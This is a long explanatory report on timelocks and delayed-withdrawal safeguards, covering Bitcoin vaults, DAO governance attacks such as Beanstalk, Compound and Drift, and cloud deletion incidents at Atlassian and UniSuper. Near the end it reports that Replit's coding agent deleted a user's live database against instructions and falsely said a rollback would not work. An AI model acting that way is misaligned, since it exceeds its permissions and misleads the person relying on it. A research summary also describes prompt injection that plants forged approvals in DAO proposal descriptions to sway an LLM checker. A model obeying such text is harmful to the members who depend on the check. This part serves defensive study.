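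In July 2026, thieves worked out the keys of thousands of wallets set up with Coldcard, a device that keeps keys off the internet, because a software flaw had made the keys predictable. According to The Straits Times' *Hackers target Bitcoin's safest hiding place in ongoing Coldcard attack* (2026), the thieves had taken about 1,367 bitcoin, worth $86 million, by 3 August. One victim, Jonathan Goodman, lost the contents of three wallets in seven minutes.

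A vault delays withdrawals, so a thief who steals the key can't take the coins immediately. It relies on a timelock, code that prevents a transaction from going through until a set time or block. Some blockchain projects also use timelocks to delay collective decisions, but a vault protects one owner's coins.

### How Bitcoin measures a wait

Miners add transactions to the log in blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each payment includes a short script that sets the conditions for spending its coins. An absolute timelock in the script prevents spending until a certain date or block, such as block 1,000,000. A relative timelock prevents spending for a set period after the coins arrive, such as 144 blocks. Bitcoin gained script commands for absolute timelocks in 2015 and for relative ones in 2016.

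A delay of 144 blocks lasts about a day, but not exactly. The gaps between blocks are random, with a standard deviation of about ten minutes each, so for 144 blocks it is

> √144 × 10 minutes = 120 minutes

The delay therefore lasts between 20 and 28 hours about 95% of the time, if the miners' total computing power stays steady. An owner who needs 23 hours to react will often be too late.

For timelocks that use dates, the network checks the date against the median of the times that miners wrote on the last eleven blocks. This median runs about an hour behind real time, but one miner who records the wrong time, by mistake or on purpose, can't release coins early.

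In a vault, the delay has to start when someone asks to withdraw. A relative timelock alone doesn't do this, because its count starts when the coins arrive. Once the delay has passed, a thief with the key could spend the coins immediately. Poinsot (2023) describes a similar limitation in Liana, a wallet in which a backup key starts to work after the coins have stayed unmoved for a set period. Owners who want the backup key to stay inactive have to keep moving their coins to restart the count.

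### From request to withdrawal

The clearest design is OP_VAULT, a proposed addition to Bitcoin's rules that O'Beirne and Sanders (2023), in *BIP 345*, worked out in detail. With a delay of 144 blocks, it would work like this:

1. The owner sends coins to a vault. Its script allows a withdrawal request signed with the everyday spending key, or a transfer to a recovery address that the owner chose in advance.
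2. To withdraw, the owner publishes a request on the blockchain that fixes the amount and the destination. Any coins left over can go straight back into the vault.
3. A miner includes the request in a block, and the delay begins.
4. During the delay, the owner can veto the withdrawal by sending the coins to the recovery address, with no wait.
5. After 144 blocks, the coins can go to the destination in the request and nowhere else. The owner can still veto until a miner includes this final payment in a block.

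The owner rarely needs the recovery key, so it can be very inconvenient to use. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest creating the key on an old computer, copying it onto paper, and then destroying the computer.

The veto moves the coins because, if it only cancelled the request, a thief who still had the spending key could file another. It also protects against the owner's mistakes, such as a wrong address, if someone notices within the day.

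Cloud deletion windows often have an exception for administrators, but Bitcoin has no administrator who could grant one. A company could give a payment agent the spending key and keep the recovery key elsewhere. The agent could then request any payment, including a mistaken one, but no setting would let it skip the delay.

O'Beirne and Sanders also propose a vault to protect against kidnappers, with a one-week spending delay and an even longer timelock on the recovery address. The owner could then prove to a robber that nobody can get the money that day, whereas a robber can't check a bank's time lock. A gang could still hold the owner for the week.

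### Building a vault under today's rules

Ordinary Bitcoin scripts can control who spends coins and when, but not where the coins go next. A rule that restricts the next transaction is called a covenant. The first step of a vault needs one because the holder of the spending key could otherwise skip the withdrawal request and pay anyone directly.

In *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, Wang describes how owners can imitate a covenant by signing transactions in advance. The owner creates a temporary key and uses it to sign two transactions, one that starts a withdrawal and one that sends the coins to the recovery address. The owner then deletes the key and moves the coins into the vault. Nobody can sign a different transaction without that key, so the coins can move only through the transactions already signed.

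The deletion is the weak point because nobody can prove that no copy of the key survives. Anyone with a copy could bypass the delay and take the coins, and the owner may never discover that the copy exists. The owner must also keep the signed transactions safe for as long as the vault exists, because losing the one that starts a withdrawal can make the coins impossible to spend.

These vaults also require the owner to choose the amounts in advance and repeat the whole procedure for every new deposit. O'Beirne and Sanders warn that anyone who sends more coins to a used vault address loses them. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) describes Revault, a system that combines signed transactions with a strict requirement for several people's signatures.

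### A theft with the watcher online, and offline

Suppose a thief steals the spending key to a vault that holds 10 bitcoin and delays withdrawals by 144 blocks. The thief's withdrawal request enters a block at 02:00 on Tuesday.

If the watcher is online, software that checks every new block finds a request that the owner didn't announce and sends an alert within minutes. The owner is asleep and reads it at 07:00. It takes an hour to fetch the recovery key from a safe, and the coins reach the recovery address soon after 08:00. In the terms of the inequality from the first section:

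> 5 hours to be notified and understand + 1 hour to cancel = 6 hours, against a window of about 24

Suppose the watcher goes offline at 02:00 on Tuesday for 30 hours. The delay ends at about 02:00 on Wednesday, and the thief, who has the final payment ready, takes the coins within a few blocks. The watcher comes back at 08:00 and reports the theft about six hours after it finished. The owner could still stop the theft if the 144 blocks took more than 30 hours, but the chance of that is well under 1%.

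The result depends on when the outage starts. If the owner needs two hours to respond once the watcher is back, the coins are lost only when more than 22 of the 30 hours remain at the time of the request. A request at a random moment in the outage falls in those first eight hours 27% of the time:

> (30 − 22) / 30 = 27%

But a thief who can knock the watcher offline will file the request immediately afterwards, so 27% is far too low for a planned attack. Doubling the delay to 288 blocks would comfortably cover a 30-hour outage, but every legitimate withdrawal would then take two days. Hiring a second, independent watcher would not make the owner wait any longer.

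### What a watchtower has to know

A watchtower is a service that monitors the blockchain on the owner's behalf. O'Beirne and Sanders describe two extremes. In one, the owner gives the watchtower a list of every coin in the vault and every planned withdrawal, and the means to start a recovery. It can then respond while the owner sleeps, but its operator learns how much the vault holds. In the other, the owner supplies only a loose filter that matches the vault's coins and some belonging to strangers. The operator learns less, but the owner has to dismiss false alarms and carry out any recovery personally.

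Neither kind of watchtower needs a key that can send the coins to any address. A watchtower that can start recovery could wrongly move all the coins to the recovery address, which would inconvenience the owner but would not be theft. A watchtower that fails to report an attempted theft is more dangerous, because the owner also hears nothing when the coins are safe. This can happen if the operator is bankrupt, careless or working with the thief. Technically skilled owners can run their own watchtowers.

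The watchtower must also distinguish a theft from an honest withdrawal. According to Wang, a basic pre-signed vault doesn't fix the final destination in the withdrawal request, so the two look identical until the last payment. Until then, the watchtower can only ask the owner whether they made the request. In OP_VAULT and some later proposals, the request contains the destination, so software can compare it with a list of approved addresses. This check would also catch a request the owner made with the wrong address.

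### Lost and stolen recovery keys

In OP_VAULT, an optional authorisation key allows someone to start a recovery, and the recovery wallet's separate key controls the coins once they arrive.

An owner who loses the authorisation key can still make ordinary withdrawals but can't veto a theft. Losing the spending key as well probably means losing the coins. A thief who gets only the authorisation key can do little except interfere with a recovery, so O'Beirne and Sanders advise writing that key down and keeping several copies.

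An owner can also omit the authorisation key, but then anyone who knows the recovery details can start a recovery. The first recovery publishes those details on the blockchain, so a stranger could use them to start recovery for the owner's other vaults with the same recovery address.

Losing the recovery wallet's key is worse. The owner can still send the coins there to keep them from a thief, but nobody can spend them afterwards. An owner who discovers the loss when no theft is under way can withdraw normally and build a new vault. O'Beirne and Sanders also suggest giving the recovery wallet an easier method of access that starts working after a long delay.

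If a thief steals that key, OP_VAULT's usual arrangement gives no protection, because the same wallet typically also controls a master key that can spend the vault's coins directly. In 2016, Möser and colleagues proposed a design in which a recovery sends the coins into another waiting period instead of to a safe address. They suggested a delay of 100 blocks, or about 17 hours. If the thief has both keys, the owner and the thief can keep interrupting each other's withdrawals. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020), which analyses a similar vault, concludes that stealing both keys therefore gains the thief nothing.

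The thief can't get the money out as long as the owner keeps watching, but neither can the owner. Möser and colleagues admit that the thief could demand a share for giving up, but they argue that having to negotiate exposes the thief to the police.

### When fees spike

Miners generally choose the transactions that pay the most per byte, so a recovery with too low a fee may wait for hours or days. This is a particular problem for transactions signed in advance. Suppose an owner signs a 200-byte recovery transaction with a fee of 10 satoshis per byte, where a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. Two years later the going rate is 150:

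> fee signed: 200 × 10 = 2,000 satoshis
>
> fee needed: 200 × 150 = 30,000 satoshis

The thief can't make the final payment until the 144 blocks have passed, so the recovery fails only if fees stay high for about a day. After that, the thief can easily outbid the owner by paying the fee out of the stolen coins.

*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a way to sign the recovery transaction so that the owner can later add coins to raise the fee. OP_VAULT would let the owner set the fee at the time of recovery and recover many vaults in one transaction. It would also make recovery transactions replaceable, so an attacker couldn't block one by publishing a version with a low fee. With either method, the fee has to come from coins outside the vault, so an owner who has locked up everything can't pay it.

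### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

OP_VAULT will probably never become part of Bitcoin in its original form. Its official status is "Closed", and its authors decided in May 2025 to stop promoting it, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT*. They now favour OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY (CCV), a more general covenant that can also be used to build vaults. The table below compares CCV with the pre-signed method and two other proposals, based mostly on Wang's analysis.

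| Method | Can the owner choose how much to withdraw later? | When can the vault fix the destination? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-signed transactions | No | At setup | Works today |
| OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY (CTV) | No | At setup | Draft, with software for activating it |
| OP_TXHASH | Partly | At setup | Draft |
| CCV | Yes | When someone requests a withdrawal | Draft |

CTV would remove the temporary key, so secret copies of it would no longer be a worry, but the amounts would still be fixed. OP_TXHASH is more flexible and easier to get wrong. Wang gives the example of a vault whose designer forgets to restrict one extra output, which a thief could use to drain all the coins without waiting.

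None of these covenants was active on Bitcoin in mid-2026, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Proposals Compared*. CTV is closest to a decision. A February 2026 forum post, *BIP 119 CTV activation client*, announced software that counts miners' support between 30 March 2026 and 30 March 2027. Activation requires support in 90% of the blocks in a counting period (1,815 of 2,016) and could not happen before May 2027. Poinsot has been building tools for OP_TEMPLATEHASH, a rival to CTV (Bitcoin Optech, 2026). OP_CAT has a finished specification and about 74,000 test transactions, but Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Activation* notes that nobody has released software to activate it.

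### Delayed withdrawals at exchanges

People who keep coins at an exchange can get a delay from the exchange itself. A post in the developers' discussion *On the possibility of evil covenants and implications for soft fork proposals* gives Coinbase's vault accounts as an example. They cover every currency the company supports, though the writer wasn't sure how many customers use them.

In a vault run by an exchange, the exchange holds the keys and enforces the withdrawal delay with its own software, so the customer doesn't have to store signed transactions or set aside coins for fees. The delay can stop someone who has stolen the customer's password, as long as the customer hears about the withdrawal and can still access the account. It doesn't stop a thief who steals the exchange's own keys, since that thief can move the coins without going through the exchange's software.

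### Would a vault have stopped the Coldcard thefts?

The case for vaults rests mainly on their design. Neither Wang nor O'Beirne and Sanders describe a real theft that a vault's delay stopped. Wang gives the Coldcard attack, which eventually reached more than 5,200 addresses, as an example of the threat that vaults are meant to counter.

Goodman lost his coins in seven minutes. A vault with a 144-block delay, about one day, would have given him much more time, but he also needed someone to warn him. The thieves emptied his wallets on the evening of Wednesday 29 July, and he checked them only after hearing about the attacks. Without a watchtower, his time to stop the theft would have run out on Thursday evening. Coinkite, which makes Coldcard, warned its customers late that week, possibly too late for him. With a working watchtower, he would have had most of a day to respond.

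He would also have needed a recovery key from somewhere else. If he had created it on a second Coldcard with the same flaw, the thieves might have worked out that key too. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest a recovery wallet that needs two of three keys, each from a different manufacturer's device.

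## Timelocks in blockchain governance, 2016 to 2026

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs a blockchain project by voting. Members hold tokens that carry votes, much as company shares do, and in most DAOs anyone can buy the tokens. When a proposal passes, code on the blockchain carries it out, whether it adjusts an interest rate or empties the treasury. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30 billion.

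Many DAOs hold approved proposals in a timelock before executing them. Unlike a personal vault, a governance timelock protects everyone with money in a project from a bad decision, even one that most voters supported.

### The DAO

The DAO was an early investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a loophole in its code to repeatedly withdraw ether, Ethereum's currency, taking about $50 million worth.

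The attacker who stole ether from The DAO couldn't spend it immediately. Members could leave The DAO by splitting off into a "child DAO" with their share of the money, and the stolen ether ended up in one of these. Its code blocked withdrawals for several weeks. The wait was part of the procedure for setting up a child DAO and wasn't designed to stop theft.

After the theft from The DAO in June 2016, the attacker had to wait several weeks to withdraw the ether. Everybody knew about the theft during that time, but nobody had the authority to cancel the withdrawal. In July, most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the blockchain that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. The delay helped because ether that the attacker had already sold would have been much harder to take back. But the remedy split the network, and few DAOs are important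 enough for a whole blockchain's users to rescue them.

### From proposal to execution

Later DAOs put the wait into their own decision process, which usually goes like this:

1. **Propose.** A member with enough tokens submits a proposal. It has a description for people to read and code for the blockchain to run.
2. **Vote.** Voting opens after a delay, which can be a week or a single block, and usually lasts several days.
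3. **Queue.** If the proposal passes, anyone can send the transaction that moves its code into the timelock.
4. **Wait.** The timelock refuses to run the code until a set period has passed. In some DAOs, somebody can veto the proposal during this time.
5. **Execute.** Anyone can now trigger the code.

The wait also helps people who can't veto a change. A depositor who dislikes an approved change can withdraw their money before it takes effect, without anyone's permission. This doesn't protect the DAO's own treasury, which depositors can't withdraw.

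DAOs provide unusually good evidence on whether people use a waiting period, because nearly everything happens in public. A blockchain records when a member made each proposal, who voted, what the code did and whether anyone cancelled the proposal during the wait. By contrast, when an engineer cancels the deletion of an encryption key, the cancellation appears only in the company's own log. Researchers can therefore look for bad DAO decisions that went through, which Sovern couldn't do for bad purchases. However, the blockchain doesn't record who read a queued proposal and thought it was fine, or why someone cancelled one.

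### Who can stop a proposal

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, chosen in May 2024. Half voted on the blockchain. The rest voted on a website and relied on a trusted group to carry out the result, so that group could block a proposal by doing nothing.

Of the 24 DAOs that voted on the blockchain, 9 had no execution delay and the others waited between one and three days. In a separate sample of 26 DAOs, Feichtinger and colleagues report that the most common delay was 172,800 blocks. That would be more than three weeks, but 172,800 is exactly the number of seconds in two days, which suggests that the unit should be seconds.

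A two-day timelock is as long as Railway's deletion window and much shorter than the seven-day minimum for deleting an AWS key. But it usually starts after voters have already had several days to review the proposal.

People do sometimes use the delay to cancel proposals. At Aave, a large lending project, nine proposals passed the vote and were then cancelled. Not all were necessarily mistakes, since a change in the market can make a sensible proposal out of date.

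Pahari and colleagues also looked at ten attacks from Feichtinger and colleagues' list in which someone acquired enough tokens to pass a malicious proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the vote. Yuan Finance also had a vetoer, who didn't cancel the proposal, and the attack succeeded. So attacks failed in five of the six cases where somebody could block them, and apparently in none of the other four.

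The difference is striking, but ten cases are very few, and researchers may never learn of attacks that fail quietly. The pattern also has an exception. In November 2023, ordinary voters narrowly defeated an attacker's proposal to take over what was left of Indexed Finance, without a vetoer. The attacker had sold their tokens before voting ended and fallen below the minimum holding for a proposal, so anyone could have cancelled it, but nobody did.

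A second attacker tried the same thing six days after the first and bought more tokens. This time the voters were losing, but a day earlier members had proposed moving the project's remaining assets beyond anyone's reach. Their proposal was ahead of the attacker's in the queue and would have run first, so the attacker settled for about $10,000.

### When the timelock runs but nobody can veto

Compound, another lending project, had a two-day timelock in July 2024 but no one with the power to veto proposals. A group of investors led by someone calling himself Humpy tried three times to take control of part of its treasury. Members voted down the first two attempts and strongly opposed the plan on the project's forum. The third proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than a million, and more than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

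Anyone watching knew about the problem as soon as Compound's two-day timelock began, but the delay gave nobody the power to stop the proposal. According to DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808*, the proposal would have moved about $24 million, and Humpy eventually agreed to a truce and returned the tokens. Compound then appointed a vetoer.

In principle, voters who missed the first vote could pass a second proposal to cancel the first. ENS, a DAO that manages names on Ethereum, explains why it couldn't rely on this. Its timelock lasted two days, and a cancellation had to follow the same path as the proposal it was meant to stop. Feichtinger and colleagues give the length of an ENS vote as 45,818 blocks, or about 6.4 days at 12 seconds each. If members start the second vote as soon as the first one ends:

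> 6.4 days to vote + 2 days in the timelock = 8.4 days, against a window of 2

The second vote would also need a majority, which the attacker might still have. As a stopgap, ENS gave 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals. It then considered a security council that could cancel them.

A council creates a different risk, because it can also cancel honest proposals. At Venus, the vetoer saved the treasury by cancelling a proposal to take control of it, although most votes were in favour. The veto looks right in hindsight, but members of a DAO with an active vetoer no longer have the final say. Pahari and colleagues found 15 DAOs with no such oversight.

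Hifi Finance may be a recent example of the danger of a timelock that nobody can use to cancel a decision. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports that a last-minute vote in October 2026 gave an attacker control and that about $1 million in collateral moved afterwards. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues listed Hifi as having a two-day timelock and nobody able to cancel. If that was still true in 2026, members could have had two days' notice of the decision but no way to stop it.

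### Descriptions that don't match the code

A vetoer also has to recognise a bad proposal. Most members read the description, and nothing forces the code to match it. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched for mismatches between the two in 10,190 executed proposals from 358 DAOs on Ethereum.

Their program first determines what the proposal's code does. It makes a private copy of Ethereum as it stood just after the proposal arrived, then casts votes on the copy from accounts that have voted in the proposal's DAO before. It moves the copy's clock past the voting period and the timelock, runs the proposal and records each action. This needs only public data, so it works equally well on a proposal that is still waiting. The simulation succeeded for 89% of the proposals.

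A language model then has to quote the part of the description that justifies each action. For a risky action, such as a payment or a change of owner, the quote must include an address, an amount or a named operation. A promise to adjust responsibilities "as needed" is too vague to justify a change of owner.

The program found 98.3% of the mismatches in 3,864 proposals that two experts had labelled by hand, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. The wording of the question made a big difference. In a smaller test, the same kind of model found fewer than half of the mismatches when asked only whether the code did anything hidden. Anyone using an AI model to check pending steps should probably have it account for each action separately instead of asking for an overall opinion.

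Attackers can also use the description to mislead the checker. Adding instructions addressed to the model, such as a forged approval from a security council, changed its verdict in up to 68% of cases. Clearly marking the description as untrusted text reduced this to 4%. Attackers who knew about this defense and rewrote their descriptions to get past it still succeeded about 20% of the time.

Across the full set, the program raised 671 alarms, and manual review confirmed 544 mismatches. Of these, 475 were careless, such as a one-line note attached to several important changes, and the other 69 looked malicious. One proposal at Pepe Cash copied the style of an earlier, honest one and named a marketing wallet as the recipient of about 4 trillion tokens, but its code sent 12.6 trillion to a different address. At Aggregated Finance, a payment of 90 ether passed with the letter "a" as its entire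 description.

The paper calls all 69 previously unreported in one place but only 9 in another. Nine is more likely to be correct, since it matches the cases the projects confirmed. The totals are also hard to reconcile, because the 3,864 labelled proposals alone contain 893 mismatches, more than the 671 alarms in the larger set. The two sets come from different sources, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

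Cai and colleagues don't report how many of the 69 passed through a timelock. If delays were as common as among Pahari and colleagues' on-chain DAOs, the figure would be

> 69 × 15/24 ≈ 43

This is only a rough guess, since many of the victims were small projects and Pahari and colleagues chose large ones. Whatever the true number, the wait didn't stop those proposals, because the search covered only proposals that ran. The search therefore can't show how many malicious proposals people caught in time. About 0.7% of executed proposals (69 of 10,190) were malicious, but this isn't the failure rate of timelocks.

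The results suggest that checking queued proposals would be manageable. The program raised about two alarms per DAO over the DAO's whole history, and each proposal cost about 8 cents to check. A member who receives two alarms in several years has no reason to ignore them, unlike an administrator who gets forty notices a week.

### Proposals that nobody reads

Checking tools help only if someone uses them, and low turnout suggests that few members pay attention. In Feichtinger and colleagues' sample, holders voted with about 5% of all tokens in an average vote.

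In 2023, an attacker tested whether anybody would object to proposals at Synthetify, a project that had been inactive for months. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, each with a seven-day vote, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal containing code to take the project's funds, and it passed without opposition.

A longer wait wouldn't have helped Synthetify, because there was no limit on how long the attack could go unnoticed. The attacker had in effect measured the detection time before choosing when to act. An AI agent that makes a mistake doesn't plan like this, but if a project has been abandoned, nobody will be there to read the notice of an accident either.

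People were monitoring Moonwell, a lending project, when an attacker bought 40 million of its voting tokens for about $1,800 on 24 March 2026. The attacker proposed transferring control of Moonwell's main contracts and cast enough votes to exceed the minimum turnout. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reports that the purchase, proposal and vote took 11 minutes and put about $1.08 million of users' money at risk.

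By Wednesday, the security firm Blockful had examined the attacker's contract and found that it already contained the steps for draining the money. By Thursday, 68% of the votes were against the proposal, DL News reported. Blockful still urged Moonwell to use its "Break Glass Guardian", an emergency group that can override the vote, in case the attacker had more tokens hidden in other wallets and voted with them at the last moment, as Humpy's group had done at Compound.

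Voting closed on Friday 27 March, but the outcome is unclear. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* lists "a $1 million governance attack in March", which could mean money lost or only money at risk. The case is good evidence that outsiders can spot an attack within a day, but not that they stopped this one.

Blockful also had an unusually easy case, because the proposal handed over control of everything. Honest errors are harder to spot. Moonwell's pricing error of February 2026 also took effect through a governance proposal, as Rekt's *Moonwell* recounts, but that proposal's purpose seemed routine.

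### Where the wait has to sit

Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost its money in an attack in April 2022 despite having a one-day wait. *Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, reconstructs the attack.

On 16 April, the attacker submitted two proposals. One transferred Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other donated $250,000 to Ukraine. Both were public for a day. On 17 April, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, deposited it in Beanstalk to get two-thirds of the votes, executed the proposals, took the funds and repaid the loan. The loan was a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the whole transaction fails if the borrower doesn't repay within it. The attacker kept about $77 million.

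Beanstalk's emergency procedure required the proposal to be at least a day old and to have two-thirds of the votes, but it didn't require the proposal to have held those votes for any length of time. A member who looked at it during the wait would have seen too little support for it to pass, and could reasonably have ignored it. The proposal was then approved and executed at the same instant.

The wait has to begin after the last event that makes the step certain. If Beanstalk's one-day wait had started when the proposal reached two-thirds support, members would have had a day to respond to a decision that was clearly about to take effect. The attacker would also have had to repay the loan long before the proposal ran.

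A delay before voting can't replace a delay after the vote, but it is still useful for other reasons. In many DAOs, members have to assign their votes to a representative before voting opens, and a week's notice gives them time to do so.

The code must also stay the same during the wait. In May 2023, an attacker at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, submitted a proposal that closely resembled an earlier one. After it passed, the attacker used a hidden self-destruct command to delete the approved code, then replaced it with malicious code. A member who checked only that the queued proposal looked like the earlier one would have found nothing wrong. A similar problem could arise by accident at a company if an agent schedules a clean-up job for Friday and an engineer reviews the list of databases on Wednesday. If the job draws up a new list when it runs, it could delete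 databases the engineer never reviewed.

### Drift

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no timelock on its most important decisions. Any two of the five members of its security council could replace its administrator immediately.

According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an attacker spent weeks getting two members of Drift's council to sign transactions they did not understand. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes, but the attacker used a durable nonce, a feature intended for people who sign offline, which keeps a signature valid until someone withdraws it. On 27 March 2026, Drift changed its council for unrelated reasons, which made the signatures useless. By 30 March the attacker apparently had new ones.

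On 1 April, the attacker sent two transactions seconds apart and became the administrator. They made a worthless token count as valuable collateral, borrowed against it and removed the limits on withdrawals. They took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes.

Days passed between the signatures and the theft, but nobody had a chance to intervene, because the attacker decided how long the delay lasted and the public record showed only some new accounts linked to council members. A timelock would have made the change of administrator itself public for a fixed time before it took effect.

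BlockSec argues that a timelock would have allowed someone to identify and block the transfer. BlockSec sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is clearly right about the time, since twelve minutes isn't long enough for five people to meet. It is less certain that the council would have spotted the problem within a day, since its members had twice approved something they hadn't understood. The strongest reason to think someone would have is that people outside the council could have looked too, as Blockful did at Moonwell.

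### When the delay holds up the repair

Compound's experience in 2021 is the best argument against long delays. At the end of September, an upgrade took effect with a bug that paid some users far more reward tokens than Compound owed them. The upgrade had already gone through a vote and the timelock without anyone noticing the bug. People noticed very quickly once the payments began, but nobody had the power to switch them off. The repair had to follow the same path as the upgrade:

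> 2 days before voting + 3 days of voting + 2 days in the timelock = 7 days

Tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens went to the wrong people. No one had caught the mistake during the timelock period, and the timelock then delayed the correction.

A DAO's timelock delays every change, including urgent ones, and its code can't distinguish a repair from an attack. A deletion window rarely has this problem, since keeping an unwanted database for another week does little harm.

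Most large projects therefore give somebody emergency powers. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, weigh these up with a formula. In simplified form, it is

> expected cost = standing cost of the power + chance of an incident × (time to stop it × loss per hour + disruption)

The standing cost covers the risk that someone misuses or steals the power, and the trust lost because the power exists. The disruption is the harm to users not involved in the incident.

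Suppose a project has a 10% chance each year of a bug that costs $100,000 an hour. If a repair takes seven days, each incident costs $16.8 million, or an average of $1.68 million a year. If somebody with an emergency key can stop the losses in 30 minutes, the average falls to $5,000 a year. Ignoring disruption, the key is worth having if it costs less than about $1.675 million a year. For a project with $100 million, the yearly chance of a thief using the key to take everything must therefore be below about 1.7%. Drift's council was responsible for far more than $100 million, and a thief needed to mislead only two of its signers.

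The 30-minute figure in this example comes from Elem and Talmon, who verified the details of 52 emergency interventions. A few people holding keys typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, a council took 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days to weeks. These were the best-documented cases, not a random sample, and only 5 of the 52 were votes. Votes had the highest success rate, but mostly in recovering money after someone else had already stopped the loss.

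Even a 30-minute response can be too slow, because a flash loan is over in one transaction and nobody can interrupt it. Harrison (2026) reports in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* that attackers took almost $9 million from Moonwell in August 2026 by manipulating a token's price. A security firm raised the alarm about an hour after the attack began, and Moonwell then cut its lending limits to almost nothing.

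Emergency powers also give attackers a way around the delay. Beanstalk's attacker stole funds through an emergency procedure. Beanstalk's ordinary proposals weren't open to the same attack because they couldn't run until voting ended. Drift's attacker stole funds through a council that could act without waiting.

Voters under pressure to act quickly can also shorten the delay themselves. In June 2022, members of Solend, a lender on Solana, approved emergency powers to take over one large customer's account. Fortune's *Solana DeFi platform Solend votes to reverse emergency powers* (2022) reports that they soon reversed the decision and extended voting to one day. A co-founder conceded that a day was still short but argued that the risk was urgent.

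An emergency key is much less dangerous if it can stop operations but can't change them. At Curve, an exchange, an emergency group can halt the payment of new reward tokens but can't freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals. A similar power would have stopped Compound's overpayments in 2021 while the repair went through the usual seven-day process. Somebody who stole such a key could interrupt the rewards but couldn't take the treasury.

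Some projects also make the power expire, so that users don't have to trust the key-holders forever. Balancer, another exchange, put a time limit on the power to pause some of its pools of money. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss. The power had expired in the older ones, so nobody could stop the attacker from draining them.

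## Cloud deletions by scripts and agents, 2022 to 2026

Cloud deletions do not leave a public record as a DAO does. Outsiders learn about them mostly from incident reviews that companies choose to publish and from customers asking for help, so most known cases ended in loss, and often only one side has given an account.

### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian sells software that companies use to organise their work, such as Jira. In its review of the incident, Atlassian (2022) explains that it wanted to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. The team that requested the clean-up supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the add-on's, and the deletion command accepted either kind without a warning.

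Reviewers checked which command the script called and how, but not the numbers it was given. A first run on 30 live sites went well because it used numbers collected before the mix-up. The next run, from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, or about one site every 1.6 seconds.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. A customer complained at 07:46, when the script had probably deleted about 300 sites. The script finished at 08:01. Atlassian confirmed the incident at 08:17 and traced it to the script at 08:53.

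Restoring the sites took up to 14 days. Atlassian had backups and limited the loss to five minutes of data, but it had never built a way to restore hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, and customers couldn't use the normal support form without a working site address.

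The script could either mark a site for deletion, which was recoverable and what staff normally did, or delete it permanently for compliance reasons, according to Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, as quoted by TechRadar. Somebody ran it with the wrong ID numbers, and because it was in permanent mode, the mistake was hard to undo.

Atlassian later planned to suspend every site for 14 days before deleting it. Users would lose access immediately, administrators would see a warning, and they could ask for the site back. Under that rule, the April mistake would have looked like this:

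> 1 hour 15 minutes to find the cause, against a window of 336 hours

The outage would still have begun at 07:38, and customers would have complained just as soon. But staff could have lifted the suspensions instead of rebuilding the sites. Atlassian's systems already suspended and unsuspended products routinely, so lifting them would probably have taken hours or a day or two. The administrators' contact details would presumably have survived too.

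Many of the deleted sites were inactive, free or small, and their owners might not have noticed for weeks. But one complaint from any customer could lead staff to the script, and its input list included all 883 sites. A mistake is therefore easier to catch when it affects hundreds of customers than when it affects one.

The suspension would have helped only if it applied to the permanent mode as well as the normal one. Otherwise, the same script could still have destroyed the same sites. Atlassian promised to block any deletion of customer data that had not first gone through a soft delete, which would prevent such deletions.

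### UniSuper, 2024

By early May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had lost a large part of its computing because a Google Cloud system deleted its private cloud at the end of a one-year term. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. Nobody knew that the system would then set a one-year term.

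The one-year delay was twelve times as long as the longest waiting period for deleting an AWS key, but it gave no protection because nobody knew it was running. The private cloud worked normally until it was deleted, so there were no early failures for anyone to notice. Google normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so the system sent no notice.

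In effect, Google warned customers only about deletions they had requested. A system that warned them before every deletion, whatever had triggered it, would have caught this one. With 30 days' notice, someone at UniSuper would almost certainly have asked why Google was about to delete servers the fund was using.

The two companies worked for several days to restore the private cloud and its applications. UniSuper's backups helped because they were in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service that the deletion didn't affect. Google retired the tool and manually checked all its other private clouds for the same problem. Without that check, any other customer with a blank field would have had no sign of trouble until their term ended.

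### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes. Fortune reports that the agent told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back.

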